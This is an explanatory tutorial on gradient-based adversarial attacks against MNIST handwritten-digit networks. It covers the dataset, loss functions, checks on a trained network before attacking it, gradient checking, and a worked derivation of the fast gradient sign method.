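# Gradient-based search for adversarial inputs against a handwritten-digit network: method, checks and common mistakes

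## The digit network, its images and what an attack changes

An adversarial input is an image deliberately altered so that a neural network misreads it while a person still sees the original. When the attacker has a copy of the network, the usual way to make one is gradient-based search. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed, computes how its error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and changes each pixel in the direction that increases the error. People often learn the method on networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, because these networks are small and make very few mistakes on ordinary images.

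### The images

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with a label from 0 to 9. LeCun, Cortes and Burges made them from black-and-white scans from the US standards institute NIST, as they describe in *THE MNIST DATABASE*. They shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, which gave the strokes grey edges, and placed its centre of mass at the centre of a 28 by 28 field. The box covers 400 of the field's 784 pixels, so at least 384 pixels in every image are pure background.

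The files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, with 0 for the background. The dataset's page describes the background as white, as on paper, but most software displays 0 as black. Attack code normally divides by 255, so pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A change of 0.1 on this scale is about 25 of the original grey levels.

Half the digits came from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, whose writing is harder to read. According to LeCun and colleagues' page, the first 5,000 test images are the clean ones. But Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced each image back to its writer and found instead that students wrote the first 5,001 and 48 Census employees wrote the rest. Anyone who attacks only the first thousand test images to save time is therefore using only the students' harder digits.

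### From pixels to a loss

*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, attacks a typical small classifier. The classifier is a convolutional network, so its first layers slide the same small grids of weights across the whole image. The first layer has 32 grids of 3 by 3 and turns the image into 32 maps of 26 by 26. The second produces 64 maps of 24 by 24. A pooling step keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which leaves 64 × 12 × 12 = 9,216 numbers. These feed a layer of 128 units, which feeds ten outputs. The network has 1,199,882 adjustable numbers, written θ and loosely called its weights. It classifies 9,912 of the 10,000 test images correctly.

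The ten outputs are the logits, one raw score z per digit, and the highest score is the network's answer. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁ + … + e^z₉)

The cross-entropy loss is L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct digit y. The loss is near zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero.

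Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, report results for one real image on a similar network. Before the attack, the network classified the image as a 7 with probability 0.9986. After an attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.15, the network classified it as a 1 with probability 0.7069. They give no logits for this image, so the ones below are invented to reproduce those two probabilities.

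| Digit | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 10.0 | 0.9986 | 6.0 | 0.2874 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.0010 | 6.9 | 0.7069 |
| each of the other eight | 0 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.0007 |

For the unaltered image, e^10 is about 22,026, e^3.1 is about 22.2 and the other eight digits contribute 1 each, for a total of about 22,057. The correct digit's probability is therefore 22,026 / 22,057 = 0.9986, and the loss is −ln 0.9986 = 0.0014. After the attack the loss is −ln 0.2874 = 1.25, roughly nine hundred times as large. The logit margin, which is the correct digit's score minus the best of the others, falls from 6.9 to −0.9, and a negative margin means the network misreads the image. Adding 5 to all ten logits would leave every probability unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter.

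### Training changes the weights, an attack changes the image

The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on the weights θ, the image x and the label y. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss while the images and labels stay fixed. Hummel and colleagues trained in batches of 128 images for two passes through the training set, a total of 938 updates. An attack starts after training and changes the image to raise the loss, with the weights held fixed.

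Training and attacking the network both rely on backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. At each layer it computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to that layer's weights and inputs, and the input derivatives are then used to compute the derivatives for the layer before. At the first layer the inputs are the pixels, so one backward pass can supply 1,199,882 weight derivatives for training and 784 pixel derivatives, the input gradient, for an attack. Training doesn't use the pixel derivatives, so training code normally skips them, and in PyTorch the attacker has to request them with one extra line. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbed images.

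The two gradients can look very different on the same image. Take the simplest possible classifier, a single layer in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. Let dᵢ be the probability of digit i, minus 1 if i is the correct digit. Then

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = dᵢxⱼ  and  ∂L/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ dᵢWᵢⱼ

For a black background pixel, xⱼ = 0, so the derivative for every weight attached to it is zero and this image contributes nothing to their updates. The pixel derivative is not multiplied by xⱼ, so it can be nonzero. Suppose the pixel has weight −0.2 towards "7", 0.3 towards "1" and zero towards the other digits. For the unaltered 7 above, d₇ = −0.0014 and d₁ = 0.0010, so the pixel derivative is 0.00028 + 0.00030 = 0.00058. This is tiny because the network gives "7" a probability close to 1, but it is positive, so brightening the pixel raises the loss. This is partly why attacks on MNIST often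 brighten background pixels.

### Measuring the change and naming the goal

The perturbation δ is the altered image minus the original, pixel by pixel. The budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, and it means nothing until someone states how to measure size. Three measures are common:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
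- The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.)

Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 and an L0 norm of 784. Turning nine black pixels white gives norms of 1, 3 and 9 respectively. The two changes are almost the same size in L2 but differ greatly in the other two norms, and none of the three reliably predicts what a person would notice. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) accordingly has a separate attack for each norm.

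Published budgets need careful reading for this reason. SecML's *Evasion Attacks against Neural Networks on MNIST dataset*, a worked example from a security library, allows an L2 change of 3.0, which cuts the accuracy of a classifier for three digits from 100% to 10% on ten images. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, also use L2 but state the budget as a fraction of the image's L2 length. Their budget of 0.02 allows a change of 0.2 on an image of length 10.

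Computing an input gradient directly requires white-box access to the network's architecture and weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the network's inputs and outputs. The attacker's goal also has to be stated. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong digit, while a targeted attack seeks a specific one, such as a 1 for an image of a 7. In SecML, these goals are called "error-generic" and "error-specific", while Inkawhich uses "misclassification" and "source/target misclassification".

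### Two forms of the search

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, sort attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks set ε in advance and do as much damage as they can within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Minimum-norm attacks set no budget and look for the nearest misread image:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the network misreading x + δ and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

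A targeted version of the first problem lowers the loss for a chosen digit t, L(θ, x + δ, t), and a targeted version of the second requires the network's answer to be t. Every version also requires the pixels of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1, since no image can contain a brightness of 1.2.

In the fixed-budget form, the loss is only a proxy for the attacker's goal of making the network misread the digit. If the correct digit keeps a probability above 0.5 (a loss below 0.69), the network must still be right. If its probability falls below 0.1 (a loss above 2.30), some other digit must have a higher probability, so the network must be wrong. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other nine digits. The network misread the altered 7 above at a loss of 1.25, but it would have read the 7 correctly at the same loss if the other nine digits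 had shared the remaining probability equally.

The two forms are related. If the nearest misread image lies at an L∞ distance of 0.12, an attack can succeed exactly when its budget is at least 0.12. But a gradient search may not find the nearest misread image, so the distance to the one it finds is only an upper bound on the smallest distance.

### Origins in 2013

Gradient attacks on digit classifiers go back to 2013, when Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (the public copy dates from 2017). Their digit classifier was a linear support vector machine, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels. They trained it on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then started from a correctly classified 3 and followed the gradient to lower its score. Each step changed the total brightness by 10 grey levels, up to a limit of 5,000, with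 every pixel kept between 0 and 1. The classifier soon labelled the image a 7, though it looked only faintly like one. When they added a term that pulled the image towards known 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. They also attacked neural networks, using PDF files containing malware instead of digits, but the search often stalled because the network's score was almost flat around the starting point. The code library *AdversariaLib* (2016) includes a script that reruns the digit attack.

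Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the problem to deep networks and gave "adversarial examples" their name. They posed the targeted minimum-norm problem in L2. Solving it exactly was too hard, so they used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the target digit. One of their MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, had a test error of 1.64%. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, or about 1.6 in L2, reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Larger random noise, at 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors in the same network, so the failures came from the direction of the change. A softmax classifier with no hidden layer also failed, at an average distortion of 0.062, so depth was not the explanation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial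 Examples* (2014) objected to the common reading of these results as a flaw of deep networks in particular. Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results for convolutional networks, but gradient attacks also fool the convolutional networks of Inkawhich and of Hummel and colleagues.

### Why MNIST is still in use

MNIST has little left to offer as a test of digit recognition, but it still has advantages for practising attacks. The main one is probably that it needs little computation. Hummel and colleagues reached 98.63% clean accuracy after only two passes through the data. Johnson and Rim could compare their training method with one that takes forty gradient steps on the images for every weight update, which quickly becomes computationally demanding on larger images.

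Exact verification is also feasible for small networks on small images. It either proves that no adversarial input exists within a given region or finds one. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) verified one image of a handwritten 6 and found that the network misclassifies nothing within a radius of 0.2 but can classify the digit as a 5 at a radius of 0.3. The method searches for counterexamples among the network's intermediate values and then converts them back into images, so these radii are not limits on how much the pixels change.

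Results on MNIST may not carry over to other data. Johnson and Rim tested only on MNIST and don't claim that their findings hold for higher-resolution images. The test set has also been in use for more than thirty years. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 test images that the dataset's makers had never released, and a standard convolutional network misread 1.08% of them, compared with 0.82% of the official ones. The ranking of different classifiers stayed largely the same, so comparisons between classifiers on MNIST are more reliable than their absolute error rates.

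## Checking the trained network before attacking it

An attack's success rate means little if the network was already faulty. If the weights load incorrectly, the network misclassifies many unaltered images, and careless code counts each of them as a successful attack. A faulty gradient makes the search fail, so the network looks more robust than it is. The checks below take a few minutes, and their order matters because later checks assume that the earlier ones passed.

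### Weights and architecture

A file of trained weights usually holds only numbers and the names of the layers they belong to. Separate code defines the layers, and it has to match the file. The quickest check is to count the network's adjustable numbers, which should total 1,199,882 for Inkawhich's network. PyTorch also compares names and shapes when it loads a file and stops with an error if they differ. If the user has switched this comparison off, any layer without a match keeps its random starting values.

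Weights can have the right shapes and still be wrong for the code. A network whose code is missing its ReLUs, the steps that replace negative values with zero, loads without an error because ReLUs have no weights. Weights copied between libraries can also be in the wrong order. PyTorch lists the 9,216 numbers that feed the 128-unit layer map by map, while TensorFlow by default lists the values of all 64 maps at each position together. Both lists have the same length, so the copied weights fit but attach to the wrong features.

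Transferring a network incorrectly is a common mistake when training it in one programming language and attacking or verifying it in another. Measuring its accuracy again after the transfer can reveal the error. For example, a small pretrained network for practising exact verification, with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units, classifies 96.95% of the test images correctly, so anyone who imports its weights should get the same figure.

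Recording the average loss as well as the accuracy helps to identify faults. A network with random weights gives every digit a probability of about 0.1, so its accuracy is near 10% and its loss is near −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Trained weights loaded into the wrong places also give an accuracy near 10%, but usually with a much higher loss, because the network gives high probabilities to wrong digits. An accuracy of 99% with an average loss near 1.46 suggests that the network already outputs probabilities and the loss function treats them as logits. Even a perfect output, 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, then gives the correct digit a probability of only e / (e + 9) = 0.23, and −ln 0.23 is about 1.46.

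### Normalisation

Many MNIST networks, including Inkawhich's, don't take pixel values between 0 and 1 directly. They expect (x − 0.1307) / 0.3081, where the constants are the mean and standard deviation of brightness over the 60,000 training images. The forum thread *MNIST mean and std* includes a few lines of code that reproduce both. Black then becomes −0.424 and white becomes 2.821. Other values point to particular mistakes:

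| What enters the network | Black pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly normalised image | −0.424 | 2.821 |
| Image without normalisation | 0 | 1 |
| Image normalised twice | −1.80 | 8.73 |
| Values from 0 to 255, normalised without dividing by 255 | −0.424 | 827 |
| Image normalised with 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Inputs should be normalized with the same constants used in training, even if those constants describe the data poorly. A user of the fast.ai library reported in *MNIST stats look wrong* that its stored MNIST values were 0.15 and 0.15. A network trained with those values needs them at test time too. Hummel and colleagues scaled pixels to between 0 and 1 and report no further step, so normalizing their network's inputs with 0.1307 and 0.3081 would be a mistake. Tiny differences in the constants are harmless. For example, the notebook *cnn standardized.ipynb* averages the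 standard deviation over batches and gets 0.3077 instead of 0.3081, which moves a white pixel from 2.821 to 2.825.

A severe normalisation fault is obvious from the test accuracy. In the thread *Weird increase in validation error*, a user's network classified every image as a 7, and the user traced the problem to the normalisation values. The test set has 1,028 sevens, so such a network scores 10.28%. A milder fault, such as leaving out normalisation, is harder to notice. It reduces the contrast between black and white from 3.25 to 1, but the shapes stay the same and the network may still classify most images correctly. Printing the smallest and largest values that enter the network is therefore safer than relying on accuracy alone.

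The values have to come from a batch that the data loader returns, because the dataset's `.data` attribute holds the raw images, before any processing. One user in *Normalization in the mnist example* printed `.data` and was puzzled to find a maximum of 255.

Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error had left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. Networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test images, so a network trained on MNIST could well do worse on a user's own scans if they are correctly centred.

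### Evaluation mode and repeatable logits

Some layers behave differently during training than in evaluation mode. During training, dropout sets a random share of a layer's values to zero on each pass, so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them, and scales up the rest to compensate. Inkawhich's network has two dropout layers, with rates of 0.25 and 0.5. The second sets the values of about 64 of its 128 units to zero and doubles the others. Batch normalisation, which many larger networks use, rescales a layer's values by their mean and variance. During training it calculates these from the current batch and keeps a running average of them. In evaluation mode it uses the stored average, as the thread *What does model.eval() do for batchnorm layer?* explains.

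In PyTorch, the user has to call `model.eval()` to put the network into evaluation mode. PyTorch gives no error or warning if the user forgets, according to the course notes *ECBS5200 Pre-Work*. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* recommends the call even for networks that don't seem to need it, because a later version of some layer might need it. Evaluation mode leaves gradients on, so an attack can still compute them, and turning gradients off does not put the network into evaluation mode.

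Forgetting to switch the network to evaluation mode is especially harmful with batch normalisation. By default, each pass in training mode replaces a tenth of the stored average with the current batch's value. After an attack with 40 passes, only about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰) of the original average remains. The attacker has unknowingly changed the network, and its accuracy on clean images may have changed too.

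Passing the same image through the network twice and comparing the ten logits shows whether dropout is still active. If it is, the logits differ visibly. Otherwise they should agree exactly, or to about six significant digits on some graphics processors. This test can miss batch normalisation left in training mode, because the same batch gives the same statistics both times. Running the image in two batches, each with a different set of 127 other images, detects this, because in evaluation mode the image's logits don't depend on the other images in the batch.

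### Label numbering

The labels have to follow the order of the network's outputs. PyTorch counts from 0, so the output for "7" is number 7. Languages such as Julia count from 1, so the same output is number 8. Random guessing scores about 10%, and an accuracy far below that is a sign that the labels are shifted. If Inkawhich's network were scored against labels one place off, it could be right only on the 88 images it misclassifies, so it would score at most 0.88%.

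Swapping the labels of only two digits causes a smaller drop in accuracy. The test set has 1,135 ones and 1,028 sevens, so swapping these two labels lowers accuracy by about 21 percentage points, all of it from those two digits. Wrong labels also ruin an untargeted attack, because the code raises the loss for a digit the network did not predict and counts the image as misread before changing any pixels.

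### Clean accuracy and its sampling error

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly, and it should be measured on images not used in training. A small convolutional network normally gets between about 98.5% and 99.3%. Hummel and colleagues' network (98.63%) and Inkawhich's (99.12%) are both in that range.

What counts as a discrepancy depends on what is being compared. Someone who runs Inkawhich's weights on the same 10,000 images should get the same 9,912 right, give or take an image or two whose top two logits are almost equal. No sampling is involved. A retrained network will differ a little because of its random starting weights, usually by a tenth of a point or so. For fresh images from the same writers, the uncertainty comes from the size of the sample. With accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

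√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.9912 × 0.0088 / 10,000) = 0.00093

or about 0.09 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range from 98.93% to 99.31%. A network that should reach 99.12% but scores 98.12% is more than ten standard errors short, so the shortfall is a fault to trace.

With smaller samples, the standard error rises to 0.30 points on 1,000 images and 0.93 points on 100, so 100 images cannot distinguish a 98% network from a 99% one. The first 1,000 images are all the students' harder digits, so a result on them also needs a reference figure from the same 1,000.

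Testing two networks on the same images allows a more precise comparison. Yadav and Bottou count only the images that exactly one of the networks misreads. Suppose one network makes 200 errors and another makes 170. Their separate 95% ranges, 2.0% ± 0.28 and 1.7% ± 0.26, overlap. But if the first network alone misreads 40 images and the second alone misreads 10, the difference of 30 is far above the threshold of 1.7 × √50 = 12, so the first network is worse. The same method can show whether a converted or retrained copy is worse than the original.

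High clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, doesn't show how well a network will perform under attack. Inkawhich's network and Hummel and colleagues' differ by half a percentage point in clean accuracy, but under a one-step gradient attack that may change every pixel by 0.3, the first still classified 14.11% of the images correctly and the second only 1.72%. Clean accuracy is useful as a baseline, and Inkawhich advises keeping ε = 0 in the list of budgets so that the attack code computes it too. If that result differs from the figure measured separately, the attack code has changed something it shouldn't have.

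### Which images the network gets wrong

A normal overall accuracy can hide a problem with one digit. The test set has 892 fives, and a network that classifies 90% of them and 99.5% of the other digits correctly still scores 98.65% overall. Its fives would be suspiciously easy to change in an attack. Measuring accuracy separately for each digit reveals the problem. With about 1,000 images per digit, the standard error at 99% accuracy is 0.3 points, so differences of half a point between digits mean little.

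A confusion matrix shows which digits the network mistakes for which others. It is a 10 by 10 table with a row for each correct digit and a column for each predicted digit. In a well-trained network, nearly all the counts are on the diagonal, and the rest are mostly in pairs that people also confuse, such as 4 and 9. If one column holds almost all the counts, the network predicts the same digit for almost every image. Two swapped labels produce two large counts off the diagonal.

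Before attacking the network, Hummel and colleagues also displayed random clean digits with their labels and the network's predictions. This check reveals images that are rotated, mirrored or inverted, and labels that no longer match their images because someone shuffled only one of the two lists. A fault that affects a tenth of the images has a 7% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 25 (0.9²⁵ = 0.07). Every misread image is also worth inspecting, since there are only about a hundred.

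Some of those images will have the wrong label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten datasets. For MNIST, they used a small convolutional network to pick out 100 test images whose labels seemed doubtful, without training it on the images it was used to check. They then showed each image to five paid online workers and counted it as mislabelled if fewer than three agreed with its label.

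Of the 100 flagged images, 15 had labels that did not get majority support from the reviewers. For ten of them, a majority preferred the digit the network had suggested. For three, a majority saw neither digit, and for the other two there was no majority. The error rate of 0.15% was the lowest of the ten datasets, but it is a lower bound, because nobody checked the 9,900 images the network had not flagged. The errors come from how NIST collected the digits. Writers copied a given set of digits onto a form, and each label records the digit they were given. Some writers may have copied the wrong digit, and some digits are ambiguous.

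The fifteen mislabelled images hardly change the measured accuracy of a network with 88 errors, but they matter when judging single attacks. If the network correctly classifies a mislabelled 4 as a 4, the code counts an error at zero perturbation. If the network has learned the wrong label, an attack can be counted as a success for changing the output to the correct digit. Excluding the fifteen images, or listing them separately, avoids both problems. The images also set a rough ceiling of 99.85% on accuracy. Exceeding it requires matching at least some labels that people reject, which is a reason to suspect leakage.

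### Leakage and the recovered test images

Leakage means that test images, or near copies of them, were among the training images. The official split avoids this because MNIST's makers put different writers in the training and test sets and, as Yadav and Bottou found, removed the one duplicate digit in their source material. Leakage therefore usually comes from a user's mistake, such as loading the training images for both sets, or pooling all 70,000 images and splitting them again at random. A random split puts the same person's handwriting in both sets, which a search for identical images won't detect because it finds only direct copies.

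The 50,000 test images that Yadav and Bottou recovered, part of a dataset they called QMNIST, offer a further test, because nobody could have tuned a network on them before 2019. The pair trained several kinds of classifier on the ordinary MNIST training set and measured the share of images each one misread:

| Classifier | Official 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
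| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 |
| One hidden layer of 800 units | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 |
| LeNet-5, an early convolutional network | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 |
| VGG-11, another deeper one | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 |
| Best combination of several networks | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 |

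Every classifier did worse on the recovered images. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to the long reuse of the official test set, though part of it could be chance. The nearest-neighbour method has little to tune, and its difference of 0.24 points is within the ±0.34 margin of error on its official result. LeNet-5 misread 0.81% of the reconstructed versions of the official images, almost the same rate as on the originals, so imperfect reconstruction does not explain the worse results.

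A sound network that scores 99.12% on the official test images should therefore score a few tenths of a point lower on the recovered ones. A drop of a full point or more suggests overfitting to the official test set. A network accidentally trained on the official test images would probably score close to 100% on them and the usual 99% on the other 50,000.

### Testing the input gradient

The last check is whether the input gradient is correct. PyTorch computes derivatives from exact formulas for each operation, and those are rarely wrong. The errors come from the code around them, which may differentiate with respect to the wrong variable or skip a processing step. To check, change one pixel slightly in both directions and see how much the loss changes:

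∂L/∂xⱼ ≈ [L(x + h·eⱼ) − L(x − h·eⱼ)] / 2h

Here eⱼ is an image with 1 at pixel j and 0 elsewhere, and h is a small step. PyTorch's built-in test is based on the same formula (*Gradcheck mechanics*, 2026). Stepping in both directions gives an error proportional to h², compared with h for a step in one direction.

The step has to be small, but not so small that rounding error hides the change in the loss. PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck* uses h = 10⁻⁶ by default and assumes double precision, which has about 16 significant digits. Networks normally run in single precision, which has about seven, and the check is then likely to fail even if the gradient is right. In the thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a correct linear layer failed gradcheck until the user converted both the layer and its input to double precision.

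Another thread, *Gradients are different on single and double precision*, shows how a finite-difference check can fail in single precision. The user's loss was a sum over 16,800 terms, and the step was 0.001. In single precision the finite differences were −1.9531, 0, 1.9531 and 1.9531, while the true derivatives were −0.4842, 1.2964, 2.9638 and 1.1156. K. Frank replied that the step changed the loss by about one part in ten million, which is the limit of single precision. Single-precision numbers between 16,384 and 32,768 are 0.00195 apart, so the loss could change only in jumps of that size. Dividing one jump by the step gives 1.95. In double precision the finite differences and the derivatives agreed to within 0.0002.

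The same thing happens when the network classifies a digit confidently. The background pixel in the earlier example of a 7 had a derivative of 0.00058. With h = 0.001, the loss changes by 2 × 0.001 × 0.00058 = 0.0000012 between the two evaluations. Logits near 10 are accurate only to about 0.000001 in single precision, so the estimated derivative is mostly rounding error.

Dropout causes even larger errors. If it changes the loss by just 0.001 between passes, the estimate changes by 0.001 / 0.002 = 0.5, more than eight hundred times the true derivative. *Mnist example gradient check* tested PyTorch's MNIST example with a step of 0.001 and got estimates that were far off, most likely because of dropout and single precision.

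A sensible procedure is to convert the network and image to double precision, turn on evaluation mode, set h to about 10⁻⁶ and test about ten pixels, which takes about 20 forward passes. The relative error is the difference between the two derivatives divided by the larger of them. For a network with ReLUs, an error below 10⁻⁴ is usually fine, and one above 10⁻² usually means a fault. The built-in test also accepts any absolute difference below 10⁻⁵. If the network classifies an image very confidently, every derivative may be smaller than that, and the test would then pass a gradient of all zeros. Testing the logit margin instead of the loss avoids this, because the margin's derivatives don't shrink as the network becomes more confident.

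When the test fails, the ratio of the finite difference to the computed gradient often identifies the mistake:

| Finite difference ÷ computed gradient | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 3.25 at every pixel | The gradient is for normalised pixels, the step for pixel units (1 / 0.3081 = 3.25) |
| 128 at every pixel | The gradient is for a loss averaged over 128 images, the finite difference for one image |
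| 0.5 at black pixels only | The code clips x − h back to 0, so only half the step takes place |
| −1 at every pixel | One of the two has the wrong sign |
| Different on every run | Dropout is active |

Disagreement at a few background pixels may come from ties in pooling rather than a fault. In a black area, the four values in a pooling block are equal. Brightening a pixel can make one value the largest, while darkening it leaves another largest, so the slope differs in the two directions and no single derivative exists. According to PyTorch's documentation, the test may fail at such points although neither result is wrong. Testing pixels on the digit's strokes, or first adding a little random noise to the whole image, avoids most of these ties.

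## Changing the image with one gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by the full budget ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the method in 2014, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. FGSM is still a common first attack because it needs only one backward pass per image.

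### Deriving the step

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) and gⱼ for its value at pixel j. For a small perturbation δ, a straight-line approximation gives the new loss:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ

The attacker can't change the first term, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible. Under an L∞ limit, each δⱼ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the other pixels, so the attacker can treat the pixels one at a time. If gⱼ is positive, the best choice is δⱼ = ε. If it is negative, the best choice is δⱼ = −ε. Both cases fit the formula δⱼ = ε·sign(gⱼ). Each pixel then adds ε|gⱼ| to the loss, and the predicted total rise is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute derivatives. Limiting the result to valid brightness gives the full method:

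x′ = clip(x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), 0, 1)

The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

The sizes of the derivatives don't affect the step because each pixel can move by up to ε regardless of the others. Moving a pixel with a derivative of 0.00058 doesn't reduce how far a more influential pixel can move, so it also moves by the full ε. A pixel with a derivative of exactly zero doesn't move, because sign(0) is 0 in PyTorch. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015), which derives FGSM as a special case of a more general step, uses the same convention.

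Under an L2 limit the pixels do share a budget, since the squared changes may add up to at most ε². The best step then follows the gradient itself, δ = ε·g / ‖g‖₂, and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂. A three-pixel image shows the difference:

| Pixel | Derivative | L∞ step, ε = 0.1 | L2 step, ε = 0.173 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.154 |
| B | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.077 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.019 |
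| Predicted rise in loss | | 0.130 | 0.156 |

Both steps have a Euclidean length of 0.173. The L2 step raises the loss more because most of its change is to pixel A, but that change exceeds an L∞ limit of 0.1.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give one formula that covers both steps and everything between them. For an Lp limit with p of at least 2,

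δⱼ = ε·sign(gⱼ)·(|gⱼ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

With p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula gives the L2 step. As p grows, q approaches 1 and the exponent approaches 0, so the sizes of the derivatives matter less, and in the limit only their signs remain. The cosine of the angle between the sign step and the gradient is ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂√d) for an image with d pixels. In the example, the cosine is 1.3 / (0.9 × 1.732) = 0.83, an angle of about 33 degrees. The angle is larger when a few pixels account for most of the gradient.

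Both steps are exactly optimal only for the straight-line approximation. According to a proof in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), the loss they reach falls short of the true maximum by an amount of order ε². For small budgets, halving ε therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. The proof gives no figure for a budget as large as 0.3.

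### The procedure

For an image x in pixel units with correct digit y, the attack takes six lines:

```
1  z = network(x)
2  L = cross_entropy(z, y)
3  g = gradient of L with respect to x
4  x_adv = x + ε * sign(g)
5  x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
6  success = (highest-scoring digit in network(x_adv)) ≠ y
```

Line 1 assumes that the network is in evaluation mode and does its own normalisation. Line 6 runs the network again on the clipped image because a rise in the loss doesn't guarantee that the network will misread the digit.

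Inkawhich's code works with normalised images, so it converts each one back to pixel units before line 4 and normalises it again before line 6. It computes the gradient with respect to the normalised pixels, but this doesn't affect the attack, because that gradient differs from the one for unnormalised pixels only by a positive factor and so has the same signs. The code skips images that the network already misreads and counts them as errors.

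The gradient doesn't depend on ε, so lines 1 to 3 need to run only once per image, however many budgets are tested. The tutorial's code repeats them for each of its seven budgets and still finishes in about two and a half minutes.

For a targeted attack, line 2 uses the chosen wrong digit instead of y, and line 4 subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives the method in this form and stresses that it was designed to be fast rather than to find the best adversarial input.

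### A linear score worked by hand

Take a single-layer classifier that separates two digits. Its score for an image is s = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, and a positive score means that it reads the image correctly. The loss rises as s falls, so FGSM subtracts ε·sign(wⱼ) from each pixel and the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the fall is

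0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.92

An image with a score of 3 ends at −0.92, so the classifier misreads it. Each pixel contributes only 0.005 on average, but all the contributions have the same sign. If every weight were 0.05 or −0.05 and each pixel moved by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the contributions would cancel. This random noise would typically shift the score by 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller than the 3.92 shift from the gradient step.

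This calculation ignores clipping, which matters a great deal on MNIST because most of each image is black. A black pixel can only get brighter, so any step that would darken it is lost. A white pixel can only get darker. Suppose an image has 634 black pixels, 50 white ones and 100 mid-grey ones, which gives it about the average MNIST brightness of 0.13. Suppose also that every weight has size 0.05 and that half the steps in each group go up and half go down:

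| Pixels | Number | Steps that survive clipping | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 634 | 317 | 1.585 |
| White | 50 | 25 | 0.125 |
| Mid-grey | 100 | 100 | 0.500 |
| Total | 784 | 442 | 2.210 |

Clipping removes 44% of the shift, so the score falls only from 3 to 0.79 and the classifier still reads the image correctly. Without line 5, the attack would have reported a success, but hundreds of pixels in its "image" would have had a brightness of −0.1. Clipping removes less of the shift when the attack mainly adds ink, for example to close the top of a 4 so that it resembles a 9.

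The clipped step is still the best one for the linear problem under an L∞ limit, because each pixel has its own allowed range and clipping puts it at the better end of that range. This is not true under an L2 limit, which all the pixels share. If pixel B in the three-pixel example is black, clipping cancels its step, and A and C could then move further without exceeding the limit. The predicted rise drops from 0.156 to 0.125, whereas scaling up the steps on A and C to reach the limit would give 0.140.

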